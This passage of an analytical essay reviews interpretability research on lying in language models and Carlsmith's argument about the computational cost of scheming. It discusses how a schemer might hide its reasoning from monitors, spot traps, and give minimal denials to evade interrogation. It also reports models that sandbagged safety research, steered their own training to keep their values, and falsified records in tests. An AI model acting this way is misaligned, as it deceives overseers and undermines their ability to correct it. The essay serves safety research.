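They then removed components and averaged the results over 200 questions. Removing MLPs at the marker tokens disrupted lying most in roughly the first 15 layers, and often made the model tell the truth. Blocking attention at different layers showed that information about the subject of the question reaches the markers at around layer 10, and the instruction to lie reaches them at around layers 11 and 12. The result then reaches the last token before the answer at around layer 13.

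Only a few attention heads mattered much to the model's lying. On questions it normally got right, removing 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced its false answers to the rate of its ordinary mistakes. When told to lie about Jeff Bezos, the intact model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it said he had founded Amazon.

The model could still reach the truth, but that does not mean it had worked out the truth and then overridden it. Some of these components carry the instruction to lie to where the model forms its answer. Without them, the model may be answering an ordinary question, like a student who never heard the experimenter tell her to lie.

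In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They told the models to judge each statement correctly, to judge it incorrectly, or just to judge it. On simple statements, Llama was right 97% of the time when told to be honest and 10% when told to deceive. Under all three instructions, a probe could predict the model's answer from the activation just before the answer. The probe worked best about halfway through each model, at layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

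Long and colleagues infer that the middle layers still represent the facts and that later layers change which word the model outputs. Their probes cannot establish this. When the only possible answers are "True" and "False", a lie is the exact opposite of the truth, so anything that predicts the lie also reveals the truth. Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each instruction, so a probe trained on lies would do equally well whether layer 14 contained the truth, which later layers would reverse, or the finished lie.

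The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama, the features under honest and deceptive instructions differed most in layers 10 to 16.

The two studies agree on where the instruction to lie takes effect, since Huan and colleagues found layers 10 to 15 critical in the same model, but they disagree on what happens there. Huan and colleagues' ablations suggest that the model is already building the lie in these layers, whereas Long and colleagues think the decisive change comes later. The ablations are better evidence because Long and colleagues did not intervene in the model to test their explanation.

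In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did intervene, using Gemma-2-9B and the same kind of task. They ranked the features at layer 20 by how heavily a truth probe relied on them, and again by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features.

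But removing the shared features did not make the model honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model gave no more correct answers than before. A probe can therefore detect the truth largely from features that hardly affect the answer, and removing features that do affect it need not make the answers more truthful.

### Evidence that the truth comes first

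Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared honest and lying runs more directly. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they calculated the direction from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, once with the model instructed to be honest and once with it instructed to lie. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

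In the early layers where true and false statements first separated, the cosine was close to 1. The model therefore distinguished true from false in the same way whether or not it was going to lie. The directions diverged from about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in later layers. This result held for many wordings of the instruction. The directions also diverged when the model played a role, such as a salesperson, that came with a motive to lie but no instruction to do so.

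This is the best evidence that the truth comes first, but the pattern is not specific to lying. In another task, the model had to say whether an object was on someone else's left or right, and the direction separating left from right in its representations turned in much the same way. The model seems to represent one answer and then convert it into the one the task requires, which is more like working out the opposite of "north" than stopping oneself from blurting something out.

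Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. The more heads they copied, the more the model's answers shifted towards the lie and the further apart the directions turned. They accept that the heads may cause these two effects separately, so the turning may not produce the lie.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, is less consistent. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put remarks naming a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice questions. Seven models agreed with the user 64% of the time on average. The logit lens showed that Llama-3.1-8B came to favour the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 when there was no remark. With the remark, the correct answer never gained a strong lead. Despite the paper's title, the user's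 opinion seems to have prevented the model from settling on the correct answer, rather than overriding it afterwards.

A model that agrees with a user's mistake may still have detected it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identified attention heads that respond to false statements and silenced them in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Agreement with users' mistakes rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so these heads had apparently been helping the model resist agreeing. The paper's logit-lens readings also suggest caution about generalizing from small models. They showed an excess in the middle layers that reached 127% in Gemma-2-2B but was absent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although other methods still found the signal there.

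A model that overrides a correct answer in its late layers is not always lying. When models miscount the letters in a word, the right count is often readable from their activations, but the last layers suppress it in favour of a wrong one, according to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models that avoided mentioning a forbidden concept, which is not lying either, though probes could still find the concept inside them, most clearly in about the first four layers.

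### Residual rank as a sign of conflict

Unlike an honest model, a lying model gives an answer that is wrong and that conflicts with what it has learned. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate these two differences using GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model. Nyoma trained one copy to answer questions wrongly when the word TRIGGER came first and correctly otherwise. Nyoma trained another copy, which the paper calls the naive liar, only on the wrong answers.

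Nyoma compared them using a measure called residual rank. At each layer, the activations for a prompt form a table with one row per token. A standard method, singular value decomposition, breaks the table down into independent patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value σ. Residual rank (RR) is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

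If all the singular values add up to 100 and the eight largest to 92, the residual rank is 0.08. Nyoma averages this over the layers and interprets a high value as a sign of conflict, because more patterns are competing. The averages were:

| Model | Honest answer | Lie after TRIGGER | Naive liar's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

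The residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for lies after TRIGGER than for the naive liar's answers. Both models gave the same wrong answers, so wrongness alone cannot explain the difference.

### What else could raise the residual rank

Prompt length could explain much of it. A table with eight rows has at most eight singular values above zero, so an eight-token prompt always has a residual rank of 0, while a longer prompt can have a higher one. In the GPT-2 experiment, only the lying prompts contained the word TRIGGER. An 11-token question can have three singular values outside the top eight, or six if TRIGGER adds three tokens. If the extra values are about as large as the others, the residual rank nearly doubles without any conflict. Nyoma could have checked this by putting an odd word before the naive liar's questions too, but reports no such control for GPT-2.

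It is also unclear which answers either model represented as correct. GPT-2 had already learned from a lot of web text, so the naive liar may have retained some information about the right answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

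Nyoma also tested three newer models without extra training, by asking them to stay in character in a story where a certain fact was wrong. The residual rank was 1.4 times higher for lies than for honest answers in two Qwen models and 2.6 times higher in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. It was higher for every fact tested. But the role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, and they called for fiction.

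To control for length, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repetitions of "Note:" in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33, closing about a quarter of the gap, and all 20 lies still had a higher residual rank than the matching honest answers. Length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation in that model. But repeating one word adds little of the variety that a role-play instruction does, so an honest instruction of the same length and variety would be a better control.

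The best evidence that role-play is not the whole explanation either comes from a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false and invented the lie itself. Nyoma compared these lies with answers to a prompt of nearly the same length that asked the model to help a teammate. The residual rank was higher for all 24 lies by Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 by Phi-3-mini. But the instruction to deceive could have raised the rank, whether or not the model lied. Comparing the lies with true answers that the model gave despite the bluffing prompt would test this.

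Uncertainty also raises the residual rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual rank was 0.198 for honest answers, 0.227 for answers the model made up because it did not know the truth, and 0.279 for lies. So more than a third of the increase from honest answers to lies can occur without any intention to deceive. The gap between lies and made-up answers was larger in Phi-3-mini. None of the models had more than about seven billion parameters, so the measure may behave differently in much larger ones.

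Even if residual rank measures conflict, it does not show that the model computed the truth before the lie. Using the logit lens, Nyoma recovered the truth from only 5% to 15% of GPT-2's lies. Nyoma also subtracted the typical difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this restored the truth in none of eight cases. Huan and colleagues used a similar method in Llama-3.1-8B and raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%.

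### Whether the same signs appear in other lies

Researchers had ordered most of these lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Some prompts told the model to invent something or leave something out, while others only gave it a reason to. The activation directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 expected by chance, so they were related but far from identical.

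Probes trained on unprompted deception classified 98% of the ordered cases correctly. Probes trained on ordered deception distinguished deception from honesty in 89% of the unprompted cases, but when the task also included distinguishing invention from omission, they correctly labelled only 16% of the unprompted inventions. A probe for unprompted deception worked well only on the text of the answer itself. Just before the answer began, it was right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The experiment therefore showed little sign of a decision to deceive before the model started writing. Yet when Luikham altered the model's activations to make it more or less deceptive, directions calculated from the point just before the answer worked best, so the probe may have missed something there.

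For *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B using prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The wording of those prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

Across ten sets of examples, a standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe had 0.721. Using a different probe for each type of deception raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. On one set, in which the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A simple probe that reads one layer therefore does not seem to measure a signal common to all deception.

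More varied training data and a more complex probe may get closer. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations and let them combine information from several layers and many tokens. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the models' reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, yet a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. A scheming AI might well deny its goal in this way, so detecting these lies is more relevant than detecting a false answer about Australia. However, researchers had trained the goal into the model, and a goal that arose by itself might look different.

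Natural examples would be a better test, but it is hard to be sure that a model is deceiving anyone. In a scenario that Smith and colleagues discuss, a secret agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it maintained this claim so firmly that they think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. If so, its false answers were not lies, because it no longer had a true belief to override.

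Smith and colleagues also distinguish deception that anticipates what someone will believe from a learned reflex. A poker player bluffs because of what her opponent might think, while an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to answer wrongly after TRIGGER may be more like the opossum. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for statements the model believes are false, whatever its intentions, but they still need evidence of what it believes.

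### Conflict without extra running time

An internal sign of lying can help an overseer catch a model even if lying is no harder for the model than telling the truth. Probes and residual rank do not measure whether lying is harder. Added difficulty would show up elsewhere, for instance as a lower score if producing the lie left less capacity for the rest of the task.

Huan and colleagues came closest to such a test. They altered Llama-3.1-8B's activations to make it more honest or more dishonest, then gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects. The model normally scored 61.3%, but it scored 57.1% when pushed towards lying and between 59% and 60% when pushed towards honesty. This is weak evidence that lying impairs the model's ability to answer, because both changes lowered the score, and a model pushed towards lying may have given some wrong answers on purpose.

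A language model performs the same multiplications whatever the numbers in its activations are, so a higher residual rank does not mean more calculation, although Nyoma suggests that maintaining and hiding a lie may take additional internal work. The model also processes the marker tokens when it answers honestly, though Huan and colleagues describe lies as stealing computation there.

A person can take an extra tenth of a second to resolve a conflict between the truth and a lie. If a language model computed the truth and then overrode it, that would be a sign of conflict, but it would not add to the running time because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

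## Which human costs of lying would carry over to a scheming AI

Carlsmith argues that deceiving usually takes more thought than being honest, especially when someone is trying to catch the deceiver. If the police ask an innocent man where he was on the night of a murder, he can think back and tell them, but the murderer has to invent an evening and keep it consistent with everything the police may find out. Carlsmith also draws on his experience of werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the few players who are secretly werewolves. While a villager only has to work out who the werewolves are, a werewolf has to work out what a villager would think in her place and pursue the opposite aim at the same time.

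How far the human analogy holds for a scheming AI depends on which of a liar's burdens come from deceiving and which from having a human mind.

### What a schemer has to think about

Carlsmith lists three kinds of reasoning that a schemer has to do and other models don't:

- deciding to do well in training, by reasoning backwards from something it wants later;
- checking whether the time has come to escape or take over;
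- undermining its developers before then, for instance by hiding a security hole in their code, and getting away with it.

He thinks deciding is plausibly easy, but checking is harder because developers can set traps. He compares the schemer to someone planning a theft or a coup in a heavily monitored state, where the police control much of what people hear and keep trying to trick them into breaking the law. A schemer that checks too little may walk into a trap, but checking too much leaves it less attention for its task and may lower its score. If it waits too long, its developers may use its good work to improve their defences.

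A scheming AI doesn't have to undermine its developers, but Carlsmith expects that doing so would add the most work. A spy on the Manhattan Project who did nothing beyond pretending to be loyal could behave exactly like a loyal employee, but a saboteur could not. Sabotage may also directly lower the model's score if the developers are grading the sabotaged work.

### How much is 0.1%?

Carlsmith's rough estimate covers only the decision to do well in training. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform up to 10,000 steps, one after another, for each input. If the decision takes ten steps and the model can't start on its task until it has finished, the share of its steps that it loses is

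10 / 10,000 = 0.001 = 0.1%

He weighs this against a possible advantage of scheming. Training may favour models with simple goals, and a schemer can have a very simple one, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. But Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of a large model's parameters. The loss is a thousand times larger, so he guesses that it matters more. However, the two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how many parameters are worth one step of computation. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

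Losing 0.1% of its steps lowers a scheming model's score only on tasks that need nearly all of them. If a task needs 6,000 steps, the schemer can do as well as an honest model. If the task needs 9,995, the schemer runs out five steps too early.

Carlsmith has other doubts about the figure. The model might do the extra reasoning alongside its task instead of beforehand, or remember its decision instead of remaking it each time, as Anna could decide on Sunday to lie on Monday. Training also might not push hard enough for such a small difference to affect the result. How much room developers give a model to reason, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more.

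People who worry most about scheming tend to expect the extra work to be small, a view Carlsmith calls "scheming is easy". An adult playing werewolf with children hardly has to try, and a capable model with weak supervisors might not have to either. Carlsmith accepts that this could be true of very advanced models. For models only somewhat better than people, he finds the view most plausible for deciding, less plausible for checking, and least plausible for undermining.

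The estimate also predates models that write long reasoning before they answer. Such a model has no fixed limit of 10,000 steps, because each token it writes adds another forward pass. If it needs 5,000 reasoning tokens for a task and 50 for scheming, it can write 5,050. Scheming then makes the reasoning 1% longer, which does not necessarily make the answer worse.

### The costs one by one

The table compares eight burdens that lying places on people with the closest counterparts in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The context window is all the text the model can read at once, including what it has already written.

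| Burden | In people | Nearest thing in a transformer | Would a schemer still bear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Making up a story instead of recalling one | Reasoning tokens spent on planning a false account | Yes for elaborate lies, hardly for a simple denial |
| Consistency | Remembering what one has told to whom | Earlier text in the context window | Little within one conversation, more across separate ones |
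| Working memory | Keeping the truth in mind while composing the lie | The context window and stored activations | Mostly no, except for plans it can't write down |
| Suppressing the truth | Holding back the answer that comes first | Later layers overriding earlier ones, if they do | It takes no extra time but may use some capacity |
| Self-monitoring | Watching one's face, voice and words | Checking its answers and reasoning for giveaways | Yes, especially if overseers read its reasoning |
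| Reading the listener | Looking for signs of suspicion | Working out who is grading or monitoring it | Yes, but models without hidden goals do this too |
| Fatigue | Tiring after long effort | None known | No evidence that it would |
| Distress | Guilt, fear and unwanted thoughts | None established | Unknown |

The biggest difference is in memory. The embezzling accountant has to remember every detail of her invented evening, whereas a model can reread its earlier output in the conversation. But the context window stores only text, and a scheming model may avoid writing its plan where an overseer could read it.

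A scheming AI can carry some information forward without writing it down, because later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. Within each forward pass, though, information only moves up through the layers, so the model can send a finished conclusion back to the first layer only by writing it as a token. This limits how long a chain of hidden reasoning can be. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that written reasoning lets a transformer with a limited number of layers solve problems it otherwise couldn't. According to Smith and colleagues, current models struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out their intention to deceive. Unlike a human liar, a schemer therefore has to choose between reasoning in writing, where it reasons best but may be easiest to catch, and keeping its reasoning hidden.

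Of the human costs of lying, the effort of inventing the lie has the closest counterpart in AI. Morales and colleagues found that models wrote more reasoning before lies than before truthful answers, although they also wrote more when told to ignore the truth. A scheming AI can avoid most of this work as people do, by leaving things out or giving a short denial.

Suppressing the truth may be even less of a burden for a schemer than for a person. When someone asks a person a factual question, the truth usually comes to mind first. But if a developer asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, its first answer is probably "no", because that is how assistants normally answer. A schemer can therefore lie by giving the same answer an honest model would give by default.

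A schemer could also do much of its checking for traps in parallel with its task. Each layer does many calculations side by side, so one part of the network can look for signs of a test while another works on the code. This uses some capacity that might have gone to the task, but it doesn't have to delay the task. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of its model Claude Sonnet 5 seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. If a model makes this distinction anyway, that part of the checking would take a schemer little extra computation. The schemer would still have to work out whether an escape could succeed, and whether someone had designed the opportunity to look real.

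Reading the listener has a counterpart in what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the situation described in the prompt. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of o3 that was told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code secretly, but decided not to after reasoning that someone might inspect the conversation.

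This version of o3 didn't need a hidden long-term goal to reason about who might be watching. A model that pursues only a high score also has a reason to do this. That weakens Carlsmith's argument, because a schemer's extra work should be measured against the other models training could produce, rather than against an ideally honest one. If those models also reason about graders, the schemer's extra work is smaller.

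Fatigue probably wouldn't carry over to a scheming AI. The after-effect of self-control almost vanished in large experiments on people, and a model's parameters don't change during a conversation. Long conversations can make models less reliable, but this applies to honest models too. Distress can make a person give up a deception, as it did with the undercover officer who found his deployment exhausting and asked to leave. Nobody has established that models have anything similar, and the argument about training would also need evidence that such a state lowered the model's score.

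### What training would let a schemer practise

In people, 360 practice trials removed nearly all of the delay in telling a particular lie. A model gets far more practice during training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through roughly 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. If developers kept asking a schemer about its goals during training and rewarded reassuring answers, its denials would become very well rehearsed.

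But a schemer that behaves well spends little of its time practising lies. If it spends its training writing good software, it gets better at writing software, as an honest model would. Like the embezzling accountant, it has little to lie about, but the lies it does need may be new to it. In people, practising some lies did little to help with others. Models may transfer skills more widely than people do, so this is only a reason to doubt that training would make those lies easier.

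Unexpected questions could be a bigger problem for a schemer than for a human suspect. An interviewer can surprise a suspect with a question only once, because the suspect will remember it. An overseer can save a conversation, restart it a hundred times from the same point and ask something different each time, and the model has no access in one run to its answers in the others. Suppose a model deleted a test that its code kept failing. In one run it might blame an automatic clean-up, and in another a colleague's request. The model has the same parameters in every run, so it may often invent the same excuse, but different questions could lead it to different details.

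Separate runs also make long-term sabotage harder. A model that hid a security hole in some code yesterday won't remember it today unless it left itself a note or recognises its own work, whereas the accountant knows which entries she falsified. A schemer can reduce the problem by saying that it doesn't know why the test disappeared, which might be true in a new run and gives it no story to keep consistent.

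### A cost can exist without training or overseers noticing it

If a schemer writes 50 extra reasoning tokens before each answer, it uses more computation, but training discourages those tokens only if they lower the score. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning tuned the length of reasoning towards an intermediate value. Training can therefore change the length of reasoning, but this doesn't show that it would remove 50 unnecessary tokens among thousands.

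*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an essay from 2025, predicts that training often wouldn't remove a model's reasoning about scheming. Its author imagines giving a model a habit of starting its reasoning with a short passage about scheming, then training it as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. The author gives the habit a 75% chance of surviving, even with a mild penalty for long reasoning.

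Training could fail to remove scheming even when it has a real cost, partly because of how this kind of training works. The model writes several responses to the same problem, and training strengthens every token in those that score above the group's average, including tokens that contributed nothing. If all the responses begin with the scheming passage, training can't favor a response without it. The passage would start to disappear only if the model sometimes left it out and scored better when it did. This is still a prediction about an experiment.

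A lie may take a model extra computation without an overseer being able to see it. The 50 tokens are obvious to an overseer who reads them, but not to one who sees only the total. A probe may also detect a lie that took no extra computation. Smith and colleagues attribute whatever success interrogators have to the stress that lying tends to cause, although people can also lie calmly. Models may have no such common internal sign of lying, and Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like deception to work differently from case to case.

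Developers could try to make scheming harder. Carlsmith suggests giving models less time and computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and building more convincing traps. But less time and computation can make an honest model worse too, and he notes that some of these measures come close to using less capable models. Punishing the visible signs of scheming is also risky. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes, may teach it to avoid detection.

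### Reasoning models that showed no scheming

DeepSeek-R1 seems to have much of what a schemer needs. It knows a lot about how developers train AI, can reason at length about how to reach a goal, and sometimes exploits flaws in grading. Yet according to *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, the reasoning of such models contained no traces of scheming in ordinary training. This was true even of R1-Zero, whose reasoning developers had not trained to look harmless.

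The essay attributes little of this to the extra effort of scheming, because R1-Zero's training had plenty of slack. It offers three other explanations. Models learn most of what they know from human writing, and people who are working hard on a maths problem are seldom plotting anything. The same parameters produce both a model's short answers and its long reasoning, so good behaviour in one is likely to carry over to the other. Reinforcement learning mostly teaches subject-specific techniques, which have little to do with scheming. For the first AIs able to make safety research ten times faster, the author lowered the estimated chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15%.

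In the comments, a researcher who had studied o3 objected that a late version of the model speculated at great length about what its graders wanted. The researcher thought R1 didn't scheme because it had no hidden long-term goals, and expected this to change as developers trained models on longer tasks. The author replied that the o3 examples came from tests that invited such behaviour, and limited the claim to ordinary training environments.

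OpenAI's later findings support part of the objection. During a stretch of o3's training aimed only at making it more capable, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it had not trained on such tests. Metagaming also became more common on difficult engineering tasks, where nothing encouraged misbehaviour. In one test, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so a model can think more about oversight without using more tokens.

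Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such thoughts affect what a model does. They trained two copies of o3 on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while an authority such as OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the second learned the reverse. If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour.

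The gap tended to grow during o3's training. A late version's honesty also depended far more than an early version's on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty. The researchers checked the method on another model, which Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit its graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 before that training. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The results also concern a wish to please graders, which can exist without any long-term plan.

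More recent findings come closer to scheming. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how training on its answers would change later models. Nobody had asked it to, and the tasks didn't mention training. A schemer would need this kind of reasoning to protect a hidden goal, though GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers wanted.

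*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, by the pseudonymous blogger N8 Programs (2026), describes similar "sparks of scheming" in two other models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tried to steer its training to preserve its values, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deliberately did poorly on safety research. N8 Programs doesn't count any of this as full scheming and found mostly benign motives in GLM-5.3 and Fable 5.2. But it is no longer safe to argue that extra effort, or anything else, keeps this kind of reasoning out of current models.

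### Whether training would wear the hidden goal away

The undercover officer Mike Chitty seldom had to act on his mission and came to prefer the life he was pretending to lead. A scheming AI also pretends for a long time, so it might come to have the goals it is faking. Friendship and habit can cause this change in people, whereas training changes a model by adjusting its parameters in whatever direction improves its scores.

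Carlsmith describes one way that this could remove a hidden goal. At first, the schemer reasons from its goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training. Training might then fix that conclusion in place, so that the model no longer has to work it out. Once the conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, the original goal does nothing useful and training could remove it. The model would then aim to do well in training, which is still different from sharing its developers' goals.

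Carlsmith also considers whether caring about a task makes a worker better at it. He imagines two equally clever men who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a large payment at the end. He would bet that the first man does better, because his tastes and habits all help him stack. If models are similar, training would favour those that care about the task itself. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight, partly because people who work only for a reward often do very well.

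A hidden goal might also change without becoming harmless. Any long-term goal gives a schemer the same reason to behave well, so training doesn't favour keeping any particular one. A model that started out wanting to make paperclips could drift towards another goal and go on scheming. If it had behaved well to protect its original goal, it would have failed, but that wouldn't help the developers much.

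Training could even strengthen the goal. If a model writes "I'll do this well so that they deploy me" before each good answer, reinforcement learning rewards that sentence along with the answer. Such a model would keep rehearsing its goal, more like Kim Philby than Chitty.

The available data fit more than one of these outcomes. In a test where o3 could falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses after the capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI is still trying to find out whether the model came to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In another test, where a high score would stop the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

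Højmark and colleagues explain why good behaviour can't establish a model's motive. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that aims only for a good grade can give identical answers while a grader is watching. Punishing mistakes may then teach the second model more about what graders reward without changing its motive.
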